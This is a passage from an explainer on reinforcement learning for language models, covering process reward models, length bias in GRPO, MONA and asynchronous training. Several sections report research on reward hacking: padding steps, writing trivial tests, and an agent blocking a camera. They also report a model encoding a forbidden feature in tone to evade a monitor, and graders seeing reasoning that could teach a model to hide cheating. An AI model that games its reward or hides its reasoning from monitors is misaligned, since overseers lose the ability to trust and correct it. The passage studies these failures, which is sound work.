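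### What do automatic step labels measure?

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, supports DeepSeek's doubts about labels. Its first author is not the Zhang who wrote the survey of credit assignment. The team trained process reward models on labels from three sources, then tested how well each model found the first mistake in a solution and how well it chose among eight solutions.

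| Source of the step labels | Training examples | Finding the first mistake | Right answer, best of 8 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| A language model acting as judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9 |

The score for finding mistakes, called F1, is an average that is high only if the model both locates mistakes and accepts correct solutions. Training on human labels gave the highest score on this test, with less than a third of the data. The first two rows use the same solutions, so the difference between them comes from the labels.

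Continuations measure whether a model can still reach the right answer after a step, not whether the step is correct. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of correcting a certain mistake each time it continues. At least one of eight continuations would then succeed 57% of the time (1 − 0.9⁸), so Math-Shepherd's rule would usually label the mistake as good. If the model has only a 10% chance of solving a hard problem after a *correct* step, the rule would label that step bad 43% of the time.

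The ranking in the last column reverses the one for finding mistakes, and none of the three process reward models beat majority voting, which scored 66.2%. The Qwen researchers attribute this to lucky solutions. They checked correct answers by hand and found that a substantial share relied on flawed steps, especially for harder problems. Best-of-8 selection counts such a solution as a success, so a process reward model that rightly gives it a low score can lose points.

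Selection tests may also have led developers to build process reward models that mainly score the final answer. In four openly available models, including Math-Shepherd's, the final step got the lowest score in more than 40% of solutions.

To fix this, the team kept only the solutions for which the continuations and the judge agreed on where the mistake was. This left about 40% of the data, and training on it worked about as well as training on all the judge's labels. With this filter and more data, their largest process reward model scored 78.3 at finding mistakes, while their outcome reward model of the same size scored 38.9. But the process model had almost no advantage in choosing the right answer from eight solutions, scoring 69.3% to the outcome model's 68.9%.

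*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) confirms that labels from continuations depend on which model writes the continuations. It uses a language model to detect when a continuation has corrected an earlier mistake, so that the mistaken step isn't credited for the correction. The process reward model then revises doubtful labels during training. The two changes raised the reward model's F1 score for judging steps by up to 27 points. Label noise is therefore at least partly fixable, but F1 doesn't measure how well a policy trained with the reward model would perform.

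### How a policy can earn points by adding steps

Even accurate step scores can be harmful if the training program adds them up. PPO normally credits each token with all the rewards that follow it. If every acceptable step earns a positive score, the policy can increase its total by writing more steps, as these invented scores for the counting problem show:

| Solution | Step scores | Sum | Minimum |
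|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, four steps | 0.9 each | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| The same, plus six restatements | 0.9 each | 9.0 | 0.9 |
| Ten steps, one of them wrong | nine at 0.9, one at 0.1 | 8.2 | 0.1 |

Summing the step scores gives the wrong solution more than twice the score of the short, correct one. Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, identified summing as a major cause of failure when policies learn from process reward models. Their method, PURE, scores a solution by its worst step. A chain of reasoning usually fails if one step fails, so good steps elsewhere shouldn't make up for a bad one.

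PURE does this without changing PPO. It multiplies each step's score by a weight before PPO adds the scores up:

weight of step i = e^(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(−rⱼ/T)

Here rᵢ is the step's score and T is a small number that sets how much the lowest score dominates. With T at 0.1 and scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9, the third step gets a weight of 0.999, and the weighted scores add up to about 0.10. Tokens up to the end of the bad step all receive its low score, while later tokens receive almost nothing.

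In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, training with the sum collapsed early, while training with the minimum did about as well as training with an answer check. The minimum removes the reward for padding, but a policy may still learn to produce text that the process reward model wrongly rates highly, such as a very short response with few steps to criticise. Adding answer checks for a small share of the problems made this less likely.

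*VeriGate* (2026) likewise describes policies that exploit systematic errors in step scores without reasoning any better. Its method uses a verifier to control when step scores count. Such combinations keep the extra detail of step scores but still rely on a check of the result.

### Rewarding progress instead of correctness

In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur and colleagues (2024) argue that a step's reward should measure how much it changes the chance of reaching the right answer. If adding back the multiples of 10 raises that chance from 25% to 90%, the step's reward is +0.65. A correct sentence that only restates the problem gets no reward, so padding a solution with such sentences doesn't increase its total reward.

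This resembles VinePPO's step advantage, but a different model, called a prover, finishes the solutions. An expert prover could solve the counting problem from almost any starting point, even after a mistake, and a very weak one would fail everywhere, so in both cases the success rate would hardly change from step to step. The most useful prover succeeds after good steps and fails after bad ones, and it needn't be stronger than the policy.

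Setlur and colleagues add each step's change to the ordinary credit for that step alone. If PPO also added up all the later changes, they would cancel, as value predictions do when λ is 1, and leave only the outcome with a different baseline. The method keeps the extra information only because a later step's change isn't added to the credit for earlier steps.

They reported better results than with an outcome reward model in both search and reinforcement learning. For training a policy, a step's usefulness may be a better thing to measure than its correctness, which answers the complaint that continuations don't measure correctness. But checking whether a solution's reasoning is sound still requires measuring correctness, because a mistake that the prover usually repairs lowers the reward only a little.

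### Step rewards from outcome labels

PRIME, a method that Cui and colleagues published in 2025, addresses the cost of labels and of retraining. It uses the idea that a comparison of two models' probabilities can provide token scores. A second language model serves as the reward model, and each token's score is

rₜ = β log(π_reward(yₜ) / π_start(yₜ))

where π_start is the starting model. Training adjusts the reward model so that the sum of these scores predicts whether the answer is right. If the scores add up to 2, for example, the predicted chance is 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 88%. Only the answer needs a label, so the program can update the reward model on the policy's latest responses throughout training. That makes it harder for the policy to exploit old mistakes.

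*BioPRM* (2026), which scores steps in laboratory instructions, notes that deriving step rewards from outcomes in this way depends on the reward having a particular mathematical form. Even then, the labels constrain only the total score, as in DPO, so the reward model must learn from many responses which tokens should get credit.

The Qwen team's tests suggest that it may learn this poorly. The team tested two versions of EurusPRM, a process reward model built by this approach. Both scored about 31 at finding mistakes. At choosing among eight solutions, both scored about 62%, which was below majority voting. But Cui and colleagues found that PRIME learned faster than training with answer checks alone and reached better results. These findings can both be true because EurusPRM was fixed during the Qwen tests, while PRIME keeps updating its reward model and combines its scores with the answer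 check.

Outcome labels can also teach a model to write out checks of a solution's steps. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a verifier that reasons about a solution before judging whether its answer is right. The reward depends only on that final judgment, but the verifier also gets better at finding bad steps. This fits Uesato and colleagues' observation that their outcome reward model had learned to check steps.

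### A theorem about the cost of outcome-only feedback

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved that under certain conditions, learning from outcome-only feedback takes much less extra data than one might expect from the number of possible solutions. If a solution has ten steps with two options each, there are 1,024 possible solutions, and each further step doubles the number.

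They compare a learner that sees the reward for every step with one that sees only the total. Both learn from a fixed collection of past attempts. The main condition is coverage: if a policy that the learner might choose would often take a certain step in a certain situation, the collection must also contain that step reasonably often. One can measure this as

C = the largest value of (how often the policy takes the step) / (how often the data contain it)

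A small C means good coverage. When coverage is good, learning from totals needs more data than learning from step scores by at most a polynomial factor, meaning a fixed power of the number of steps. If the power were 2, a 10-step task would need up to 100 times as much data and a 20-step task up to 400 times as much, so the multiple would grow with the number of steps but wouldn't double with each one.

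Suppose ten questions each have two options, and the data contain random answers. A policy that always chooses the right option does so twice as often as the data at each question, so C is 2. Its complete set of answers is 1,024 times as common under that policy as in the data. The proof shows that the amount of data the learner needs can depend on the 2 instead of the 1,024. Roughly, this is because a wrong estimate of one step's reward also shows up in the total rewards of many different attempts that contain the step.

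The theorem weakens the claim that step labels are necessary for learning long tasks. It is less helpful for deciding whether they are worth paying for, because a factor of 100 that doesn't matter in the proof would make training unaffordable. The theorem also covers only the amount of data needed, not the computation, so it doesn't show that PPO or GRPO would learn this efficiently.

The coverage condition is also much harder to meet for text. In the ten-question example, the situation at question 10 doesn't depend on the earlier answers. For a language model, the situation includes everything written so far, so covering the last step means covering the entire solution. If the ten answers formed one text, C would be 1,024. Language models can apply what they learn from one text to another, which makes the problem less severe, but this simple measure of coverage doesn't account for that.

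Developers apply a rough version of the condition when they choose training problems. The RLHF Book reports that many keep only the problems their starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, more than 99% of groups of eight answers contain no success, and GRPO gets no training signal from them. Step labels could still identify which of those failed answers started well. They are probably most useful on such hard problems, but labels from continuations are also least reliable there.

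Jia and colleagues prove that if a program can check answers and continue solutions from the middle, the advantage of each step under any policy can serve as an ideal process reward. This result also fits the case for rewarding progress, but the proof assumes exact advantages, and a sample of eight continuations gives only estimates.

### Step scores for agents

A correct step is harder to define for agents. An agent repairing software may open the wrong file and learn something useful from it. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) observes that such an action is not clearly right or wrong and that developers have to estimate its correctness from the eventual outcome. Many process reward models for agents are therefore closer to value functions than to checks on whether each step is correct.

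The paper itself proposes checking each step with a program instead of a learned model. Every operation declares what type of result it must produce, and the program checks that the result has that type. This needs no step labels and leaves no learned scorer to exploit. But a type check may miss a wrong value. In the lucky solution, 10 and 20 are both whole numbers, so a check that requires only a whole number would accept either.

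Reliable checks on intermediate steps are often missing, and 32 of the 42 papers in Zhang's audit proposed methods to address this. Zhang treats process reward model scores as stand-ins for credit until researchers have compared them with what happens when a model continues from the same point or takes a different action.

Step scores are useful for finding mistakes, and good ones can help choose among solutions, though sometimes hardly more than a good outcome score does. Training with them has improved results in several recent research experiments, but there is little public evidence that it works better than checking the final answer at the scale of leading models.

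### When does a step score arrive?

Step scores, like final-answer scores, usually arrive after the model has finished writing. Lightman and colleagues' process reward model reads the completed solution and produces all the step scores in a single pass. The training program then uses them together to update the policy. In Math-Shepherd's training, the reward "at the end of each reasoning step" refers to a position in the text rather than a moment during the writing.

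Waiting also makes no difference to the scores from a process reward model that reads from left to right. Its score for step 2 depends only on the text up to that point, so it would be the same if the program had requested it before the language model wrote step 3. Step scores differ from an outcome score in which tokens they apply to. An outcome score of 0 counts against all four steps of the forgetful solution, while step scores can single out step 3.

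Uesato and colleagues' training with a process reward model is an exception. Their program generated 96 candidates for each step, kept the one with the highest score, and had the model continue from there. The scores therefore affected the rest of each solution while it was being written, but the policy's weights stayed the same until the solutions were complete and the model began learning to imitate them.

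## What unintended behaviour can whole-response credit reinforce?

A reward can seem to change an animal's behaviour even when it doesn't depend on what the animal does. In *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948), the psychologist B. F. Skinner described eight hungry pigeons that got five seconds' access to food every 15 seconds, regardless of what they were doing. Six developed habits so distinct that two observers agreed perfectly when counting each instance. One bird turned counter-clockwise, another repeatedly thrust its head into an upper corner of the cage, and two swung their heads like pendulums.

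None of these habits affected the delivery of food, so ΔP was zero. Skinner attributed them to accidental contiguity. A bird happens to be turning when food arrives, so it turns more often, which makes it more likely to be turning when food next arrives. One bird hopped from foot to foot, and after Skinner stopped the food, it hopped more than 10,000 times before the habit nearly disappeared. When he later extinguished the hop again and restarted the food, the bird began walking around the cage.

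*The "Superstition" Experiment* (Staddon and Simmelhag, 1971) repeated the procedure with more detailed records. Four pigeons got free food every 12 seconds in one phase and at irregular intervals averaging 8 seconds in another, while an observer pressed a button for each kind of behaviour. Soon after eating, the birds circled, flapped their wings or pecked the floor. Staddon and Simmelhag called these interim activities, and food rarely followed them directly. Later in each interval, the birds settled into a terminal response that lasted until the food came. In almost every case, this was pecking at the wall around the feeder.

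Accidental reinforcement doesn't explain how the pecking began. In the first few sessions, three of the four birds spent most of their time with their heads in the feeder opening, so food followed that behaviour more often than any other. On Skinner's account, the behaviour should have become stronger. Instead, pecking abruptly replaced it. One bird that had not pecked the wall before made the switch between the seventh and eighth sessions. Pigeons naturally peck at food, and Staddon and Simmelhag argued that the birds had come to peck when food was due. They didn't think this explained every case, since one bird kept its head in the feeder until the schedule changed.

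The feeder's position also affects the behaviour. When later experimenters put it in the middle of the floor of a large chamber, pigeons circled instead of pecking the wall. But Skinner still calls the form of the ritual unpredictable in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's extract from *Upon Further Reflection*. He may sometimes have been watching interim activities, which vary more from bird to bird.

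### Accidents and regular advantages

Whole-response credit also reinforces behaviour by accident, such as ending a correct answer with a friendly summary. But Skinner's loop, in which a habit gets more reinforcement as it becomes more common, doesn't develop in the same way.

The credit for an irrelevant phrase averages to zero over many responses, however common the phrase has become. If the model writes it 90% of the time and every response has an advantage of 1, the phrase's logit rises by 0.1 in nine responses out of ten and falls by 0.9 in the tenth. A short training run may still produce a habit by chance, and a second run would probably produce a different one.

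Whole-response credit reinforces a habit if responses that contain it score higher on average, and extra samples don't correct this. Suppose a model begins half its solutions with "We need" and half with "Let's", and gets 30% of the first kind right but only 20% of the second. The logit for "We need" then rises by an average of 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.3 − 0.2) = 0.025 per response, and more responses only make this rise more certain. The words themselves may have no merit, since the model may just reason more carefully after one opening than after the other. If a reward model gives higher scores to a confident tone, training reinforces that tone in the same way, whether or not the confidence is justified.

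As with the pigeons' pecking, though, some habits that people attribute to reinforcement were there before it started. DeepSeek-R1-Zero became known for "aha moments", in which it stopped to question its own reasoning. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave 500 maths questions to its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and found that the base model already wrote "Aha", "wait" and "verify the problem" fairly often. R1-Zero did so more often, but its answers weren't necessarily more accurate when it did.

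### Why wrong answers can get longer

An update rule can also favour a feature that has no effect on the reward. Response length is the best-known case. The original version of GRPO averages over the tokens in each response before it averages over the group. Leaving out clipping, each token in response i therefore gets the weight

wᵢ = Aᵢ / (G × Lᵢ)

where Aᵢ is the response's advantage, G is the number of responses in the group, and Lᵢ is the response's length in tokens. A long correct answer gets less reinforcement per token than a short one. A long wrong answer also gets less punishment per token.

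Suppose two wrong answers are identical for 99 tokens. One then stops at token 100, and the other rambles on to token 500. The model was equally likely to do either. Both have an advantage of −0.58, as in a group with two correct answers out of eight. Here is how each affects the decision to stop, leaving out G, which is the same for both:

| | Stops at token 100 | Continues to token 500 |
|---|---|---|
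| Weight per token | −0.0058 | −0.0012 |
| Change in the logit for stopping | −0.0029 | +0.0006 |

The changes add up to −0.0023, so the model becomes less likely to stop, even though stopping did not affect the reward. Without the division by length, the changes would be −0.29 and +0.29, which cancel. For two correct answers, the signs are reversed and the model becomes more likely to stop early.

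The advantages in a group add up to zero, so the pushes towards stopping and continuing cancel if right and wrong answers have the same mix of lengths. But the text before the stop usually differs between right and wrong answers, so a model can learn to finish quickly when a solution is going well and to carry on when it isn't. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) likewise describes the length bias as modest in GRPO because right and wrong answers roughly balance. It finds a stronger bias in GSPO, which clips far more tokens because it applies its limit to whole responses. It also proposes a version of GSPO without the bias.

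Liu and colleagues compared GRPO with Dr. GRPO, their corrected version, on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Responses grew longer with both methods as rewards improved, but with GRPO they kept growing after the improvement slowed. Dr. GRPO prevented this and made wrong answers on the test problems much shorter, without reducing accuracy. Liu and colleagues argue that the bias Dr. GRPO corrects may account for part of the growth in R1-Zero's response length, which many people had taken as a sign of deeper reasoning.

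Their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length, because Dr. GRPO also stops dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards. *RL in Name Only?* provides some separate evidence about the role of wrong answers. In its experiments, a simpler training method produced longer outputs when it used both right and wrong answers than when it used only right ones.

The same bias appeared in PPO code as well as GRPO. PPO's formula doesn't divide by length, but Liu and colleagues found that all five public PPO programs they checked did, including the code for Open-Reasoner-Zero. They suspect that programmers carried the division over from pretraining, where it is harmless because every block of text has the same length.

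Dr. GRPO divides each response's loss by a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens allowed, instead of by the response's length. Averaging over all the tokens in a group, now common in training software, also removes the length bias within that group. These corrections don't necessarily change what else a model learns. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) used the unbiased version to rerun experiments on learning from right and wrong answers and found the same pattern of performance.

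### Training the reasoning without grading it

Reasoning models write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they give an answer. A program that checks the answer ignores this text, but the policy update doesn't:

update = A × [∇log π(reasoning) + ∇log π(answer, given the reasoning)]

In the counting problem, the answer "40" takes up only a token or two, so nearly all of the update applies to the reasoning. Reasoning that leads to correct answers becomes more likely, even if it is false or a person couldn't follow it. The lucky solution's two mistakes get the same credit as its answer. If garbled shorthand led to 40 as often as clear sentences did, the reward would not favour the clear sentences.

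This matters for safety because developers use the written reasoning to look for misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that a model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that leaves it out. Research from 2025 showed that training pressure can make written reasoning less informative without stopping the behaviour it should reveal.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, and invented loan applications. The model first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. A second model, the monitor, penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time.

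With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model soon scored higher than it could have without using nationality, yet the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. The model was now conveying nationality through the tone of the rewritten text. In one example, it described the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers switched only the nationalities, the model's performance dropped sharply, which confirmed that its decisions depended on them.

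In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score, so the model earned a reward for mentioning nationality. The model still didn't mention nationality and still encoded it in the tone. Farquhar and colleagues think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before training. The reward for correct decisions may therefore have been enough to produce the hidden signal without the monitor's penalty. The experiment also used a summary that the model passed to its own next step, which is not quite the same as private reasoning before an answer.

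#### Keeping graders away from the reasoning

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI recommended hiding a model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. A grader that sees the reasoning may penalise a confession to cheating, and the model could then reduce the penalty by omitting the confession while still cheating. OpenAI also advised developers to avoid rewarding the cheating itself.

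Developers haven't always kept the two apart. OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that graders had seen the reasoning in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found no clear loss of monitorability but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure, and it still expects that enough pressure of this kind would cause harm. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* and added that Anthropic had made the same mistake.

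Hiding the reasoning from the grader removes a direct incentive to make it look good. The answer's reward can still change the reasoning, because the update includes every token the model wrote.

### Judging the plan instead of the result

One response is to judge each step by whether it makes sense, instead of using results as the reward. *The spectrum* (Stuhlmüller and Byun, 2022), from the research organisation Ought, sets out the safety case for this approach. It calls systems "process-based" if they divide a task into steps people can understand and supervise directly, and "outcome-based" if they learn from final results. The James Webb Space Telescope is an example of relying on process. Engineers expected it to work because they understood its parts and its deployment plan, not because they had watched many similar telescopes succeed.

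Stuhlmüller and Byun give two reasons to reward the process a system follows rather than its results. Some tasks, such as forecasting the effects of a policy over decades, don't produce results in time to train on. And it may be easier for a capable system to corrupt the measure of success, for example by tampering with the sensors that report the result, than to succeed. Tampering with those sensors doesn't increase the reward if the reward doesn't depend on the result.

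Process reward models that learn from sampled continuations don't meet this standard, because they still judge steps by outcomes.

*MONA* turned the safety argument into a training method, myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits a step with its own reward and, after discounting, with all the later ones:

rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …

MONA credits it only with

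rᵢ + aᵢ

where aᵢ is a judge's estimate of how useful the step will be, made without seeing what happens next. A step is usually a whole turn, not a token. The model can still learn to make long plans, but only if the judge can see in advance why each step is a good idea.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this on a programming task in which Gemini 1.5 Flash first wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. They graded the tests for correctness, but not for how thoroughly they covered the problem. They then graded the program on how many of those tests it passed. These invented scores show the problem, with γ at 1:

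| Tests the model wrote | Score for tests | Score for program | Ordinary credit for tests | MONA credit for tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| Correct but trivial | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 0.9 |

With ordinary training, the model learned to write trivial tests, such as ones that all had the same correct output, and programs that did little more than pass them. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, its measured reward was lower and its programs were better. The result held across ten runs of each method. However, the researchers had first prompted the model to write incorrect programs so that it had room to improve.

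In the loan task, MONA reached roughly the best score possible without using nationality, and switching nationalities made little difference. A third experiment used a simple simulated grid, where an agent earned a point for each box it pushed into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera and push in both boxes, while the MONA agent pushed in one. Less accurate approval made the intended task harder to learn, but even with very noisy approval, some planning horizons produced good performance without cheating.

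The protection depends on where the approval comes from. In another version of the loan task, the researchers based approval on the decisions a frozen copy of the model made after reading the rewritten application. This made the reward depend on the outcome again, and the trained model went back to signalling nationality through tone because the frozen copy responded to it.

#### What the judge might miss

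The obvious drawback of judging each step instead of the final result is lower capability. Ought concedes that training the whole system on results will almost always do better on any single measure. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's "Move 37", which looked like a mistake to expert Go players but turned out to be brilliant. A judge who had to approve each move in advance would probably have rejected it. In Go, where the rules define winning exactly, rejecting such a move would make the system play worse and bring no benefit. But when the reward is only a rough measure of what people want, a strategy nobody understands may be brilliant or may exploit flaws in the measure.

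OpenAI hoped to avoid this trade-off after Lightman and colleagues' results in mathematics. It wrote in *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* that process supervision might be both more capable and better aligned if the results carried over to other fields. Developers of reasoning models then mostly chose to reward correct final answers. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025 because they considered the risks still limited. That judgement predates incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026.

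Judges can also approve bad steps. MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing a program that recognises the expected test cases and returns stored answers. It also doesn't prevent flattery, where one pleasing response is enough to earn approval. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making steps small enough to judge accurately, but that becomes harder as systems become able to do more in one step.

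A result sometimes reveals a mistake that no judge could have noticed beforehand. A software fix may look sound to a reviewer but crash the next day. Liang and colleagues have proposed showing judges the simulated consequences of a model's answers, so that they stop rewarding advice that merely sounds good. Farquhar and colleagues object that this gives the model a reason to manipulate those consequences, as happened with the frozen copy. A better forecaster doesn't fully solve the problem. If a prediction market supplied the approval in the loan task, traders might notice the hidden signal and correctly predict a high score without revealing that the score came from nationality.

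The choice therefore depends on whether the errors a judge makes by relying on foresight are more dangerous in a given task than those a model can conceal with a good result. MONA's experiments show that the second kind can occur, but the researchers designed all three tasks to reward cheating, and the two with language models had only two steps. The experiments don't show how often a judge's foresight would fail in a repair that takes a hundred steps.

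## Does temporal contiguity have a counterpart in language-model training?

A person who shapes a pigeon's pecking by hand can deliver the food one second late and still succeed, but not ten seconds late. Developers of language models may face a similar limit, depending partly on how closely the models' training resembles the pigeon's. Writers disagree about how close the resemblance is.

### Is it operant conditioning?

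*Pivotal role of reinforcement learning in modern large language models*, an explainer on work at Harvard's Kempner Institute, begins with Skinner and his rats. It compares operant conditioning to rewarding a dog with treats and describes "an important thread" between Skinner's work and the current AI boom. Crair (2025), in an article about Skinner's secret wartime project to make bombs more precise, calls the reinforcement learning behind the most advanced AI systems "far more pigeon than human".

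One argument for a close parallel is that a score with a positive advantage makes a response more frequent, as a reinforcer does. The definition of a reinforcer doesn't mention pleasure or desire, so it applies whether or not a language model can have either. Singh, Lewis and Barto, in a 2009 paper quoted by Lambert and colleagues, also argue that programs with value functions create conditioned rewards because "predictors of primary rewards act as rewards themselves". PPO has a value function of this kind.

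Ringer (2022), in *Models Don't "Get Reward"*, argues that training a model is unlike training a dog with biscuits. A dog likes biscuits, so a biscuit gives it a reason to sit. In reinforcement learning, the model acts through a number of episodes, the program works out afterwards how good the actions were, and gradient descent then changes the model's weights without the model receiving anything. Ringer compares this to asking a hundred dogs to sit, breeding the ones that do, and killing the rest. This eventually produces a dog that sits on command, without any dog having been given a biscuit.

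Ringer is right that a rat tastes the pellet, while the score normally never appears in the text a model reads, though a commenter on the essay points out that a developer could put it there. But breeding is also a poor comparison, and another commenter warns against thinking only about selection. A breeder chooses among dogs that already differ, whereas gradient descent calculates how to change each weight to make a particular response more likely. It also changes the same weights that produced the response, which is more like one dog learning than like breeding a new generation.

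One of Ringer's examples fits both views. Researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the right end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still ran to the right. Ringer explains that the reward had selected for "always move right" as much as for "move towards the coin". An animal psychologist would have expected this result, since Grice moved the white alley from side to side so that rats couldn't get all the food by always turning the same way.

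Turner (2022) makes a related argument about methods such as PPO and REINFORCE in *Reward is not the optimization target*. Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The reward strengthens whatever led the robot to put the rubbish in the bin, such as recognising it and reaching for it. The robot need not come to want the button pressed, because no such desire led to the behaviour. Turner suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater".

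This objection applies to treating reward as the model's goal, not to treating it as a reinforcer. Turner even describes reward's proper role as encoding "a reinforcement schedule". The dog owner's explanation, that the dog sits in order to get a biscuit, may not carry over to language models. Skinner's kind of explanation requires only a consequence and a change in behaviour.

Turner originally wrote in the essay that reward reinforces the computations that came before it, but later corrected this to say only that reward gives more weight to certain actions in certain situations. The earlier two-token example shows the problem with the original claim. When the model writes b and scores 0, the update makes a more likely, even though the model didn't write a.

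The policy gradient multiplies the change to the weights by the reward minus its baseline. We can call this reinforcement because it changes behaviour in the way the definition requires, but the definition doesn't cover how timing affects the change. To find out whether contiguity matters, we have to alter the timing and see whether the update changes.

### What happens if the program waits a day?

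Suppose a program has saved eight answers to the counting problem. One copy of the program scores them and updates the model immediately, while another copy waits until the next day. Leaving out clipping and any drift penalty, both add up

advantage × ∇log π(token)

over all the tokens. Neither factor depends on the time. If the weights, the scores and the program's settings haven't changed, both copies make the same update, apart from any rounding differences between machines. It also makes no difference whether the program scores the answers before or after the wait.

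One extra second of delay determined whether Yamaguchi's head-fixed mice learned. Gallistel thinks a delay matters only in proportion to the usual time between events. For the stored answers, even that proportion is irrelevant, because the program would calculate the same update without any record of when the model wrote them.

In one respect, though, the stored answers are more like Gallistel's account of memory than a fading trace. He proposes that animals keep a "temporal map", a time-stamped record of past events, and look back through it when a reward arrives. Both the map and the saved text let a late reward reach an old action at full strength. But Gallistel's animals learn by comparing the intervals between events, and he says that learning from one or two rewards in this way is not gradient descent.

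The time between rewards doesn't affect how much a model learns from each one either. Burke's mice learned more from each reward when rewards were further apart, but a model learns just as much from each update if a developer leaves ten minutes between updates. GRPO gives extra weight to a rare success, but this is only a loose parallel, because "rare" there means that few attempts succeed, however long the attempts take.

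A developer can let a slow test run overnight or give an expert a week to mark an answer without weakening what the model learns, as long as the model's weights stay the same in the meantime.

### What if the model changes while the answer waits?

Developers often don't want to keep the weights fixed while a batch of answers is generated. Some answers take much longer than others, and waiting for the slowest one leaves expensive hardware idle. In asynchronous training, some machines generate answers while others update the model, so an answer may come from a version of the policy that is several updates old. Researchers call this staleness or policy lag.

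Li, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, measure it by counting the updates between the version that wrote each token and the version about to learn from it, then averaging over the answer. Suppose version 10 writes the first 200 tokens of a 500-token answer and version 12 writes the other 300. The program uses the answer to train version 15. The first group of tokens is five updates old and the second is three, so the average lag is

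(200 × 5 + 300 × 3) / 500 = 3.8 updates.

Of the total lag of 3.8, 0.8 built up while the model was writing the answer and 3 while the finished answer waited in a queue. If training stopped overnight, the lag would not change.

#### The probability-ratio correction

The policy gradient requires an average over the answers that the current model would write, but the saved answers came from an older one. The program can correct for this by weighting each answer by

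P_now(answer) / P_then(answer).

If the model has become half as likely to write an answer, the answer is now overrepresented in the saved data, so it should count half as much. This correction is exact on average, as long as the old model could have written any answer the current one might write.

The tokens' ratios multiply. If each of 100 tokens has become just 2% less likely, each has a ratio of 0.98, and the whole answer has a ratio of 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 0.13. With 500 such tokens, the ratio would be about 1 in 24,000. An answer whose 100 tokens had each become 2% more likely would have a ratio of about 7.2, so it would count about 55 times as much as the first answer. A few answers can therefore dominate the update, which makes it very noisy.

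PPO and GRPO avoid the huge products by weighting each token only by its own ratio, here 0.98, and clipping to limit the effect of large changes. This is an approximation because it corrects for the change in how likely the model is to write a token at a given point, but not for the change in how likely it is to reach that point.

The correction depends on what the model has learned during the lag, so the same lag can increase the credit for one answer and reduce it for another. A ratio of 0.13 reduces an answer's weight, which resembles the weakening of a delayed reward, but an answer that training has since made more likely gets more weight as the lag grows. The average ratio over all the old model's possible answers is always exactly 1.

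#### How much lag can training tolerate?

In *DORA* (2026), which describes an asynchronous training system, answers one update old were correct as often as answers with no lag when the problems were similarly difficult. Across all problems, 55.6% of the older answers were correct, compared with 58.9% of the fresh ones. This gap arose because hard problems need longer answers, which are more likely to be unfinished when an update comes. The median length was 1,495 tokens for the older answers and 1,015 for the fresh ones. The pass rate measures only the quality of the old answers, and a model might still learn badly from good answers if its probabilities have changed too much.

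Li and colleagues tested learning more directly by training Qwen3-8B with different limits on the lag. The model improved more slowly as they raised the limit, and slowest at eight updates, the highest limit they describe. But removing the lag can waste time. Their method, PACE, discards some finished answers when too many are waiting. It matched the performance of ordinary synchronous training with 47.1% less GPU time.

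When choosing which answers to keep, PACE gives less weight to lag that built up during writing if an updated model still gives the text written so far about the same probabilities. Choosing by age alone would throw out too many answers to hard problems. Comparing probabilities is also a better measure than counting updates, since an update may hardly affect a particular answer.

Ordinary GRPO degrades badly at larger lags. *BAPO* (2025) found that training became less stable and that clipping affected more tokens as the data got older. In *GAC* (2026), GRPO did worse than synchronous training at a lag setting of 16 and collapsed at 32. At a lag setting of 16, a method that controls how closely successive gradients align nearly matched synchronous training, averaging 53.7% against 53.8% on seven reasoning benchmarks with Qwen3-8B. Other methods designed for old data scored 4 to 5 points lower.

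The size of the updates matters as well as their number, because a small update moves the model less than a large one. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, varied the learning rate and the number of updates before the machines generating answers received the new weights. They used two small Llama models and GRPO without extra correction for lag. The table shows how many updates each model completed before its reward suddenly collapsed. The results were the same for both models.

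| Updates between refreshes | Learning rate 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 64 | stable | stable |
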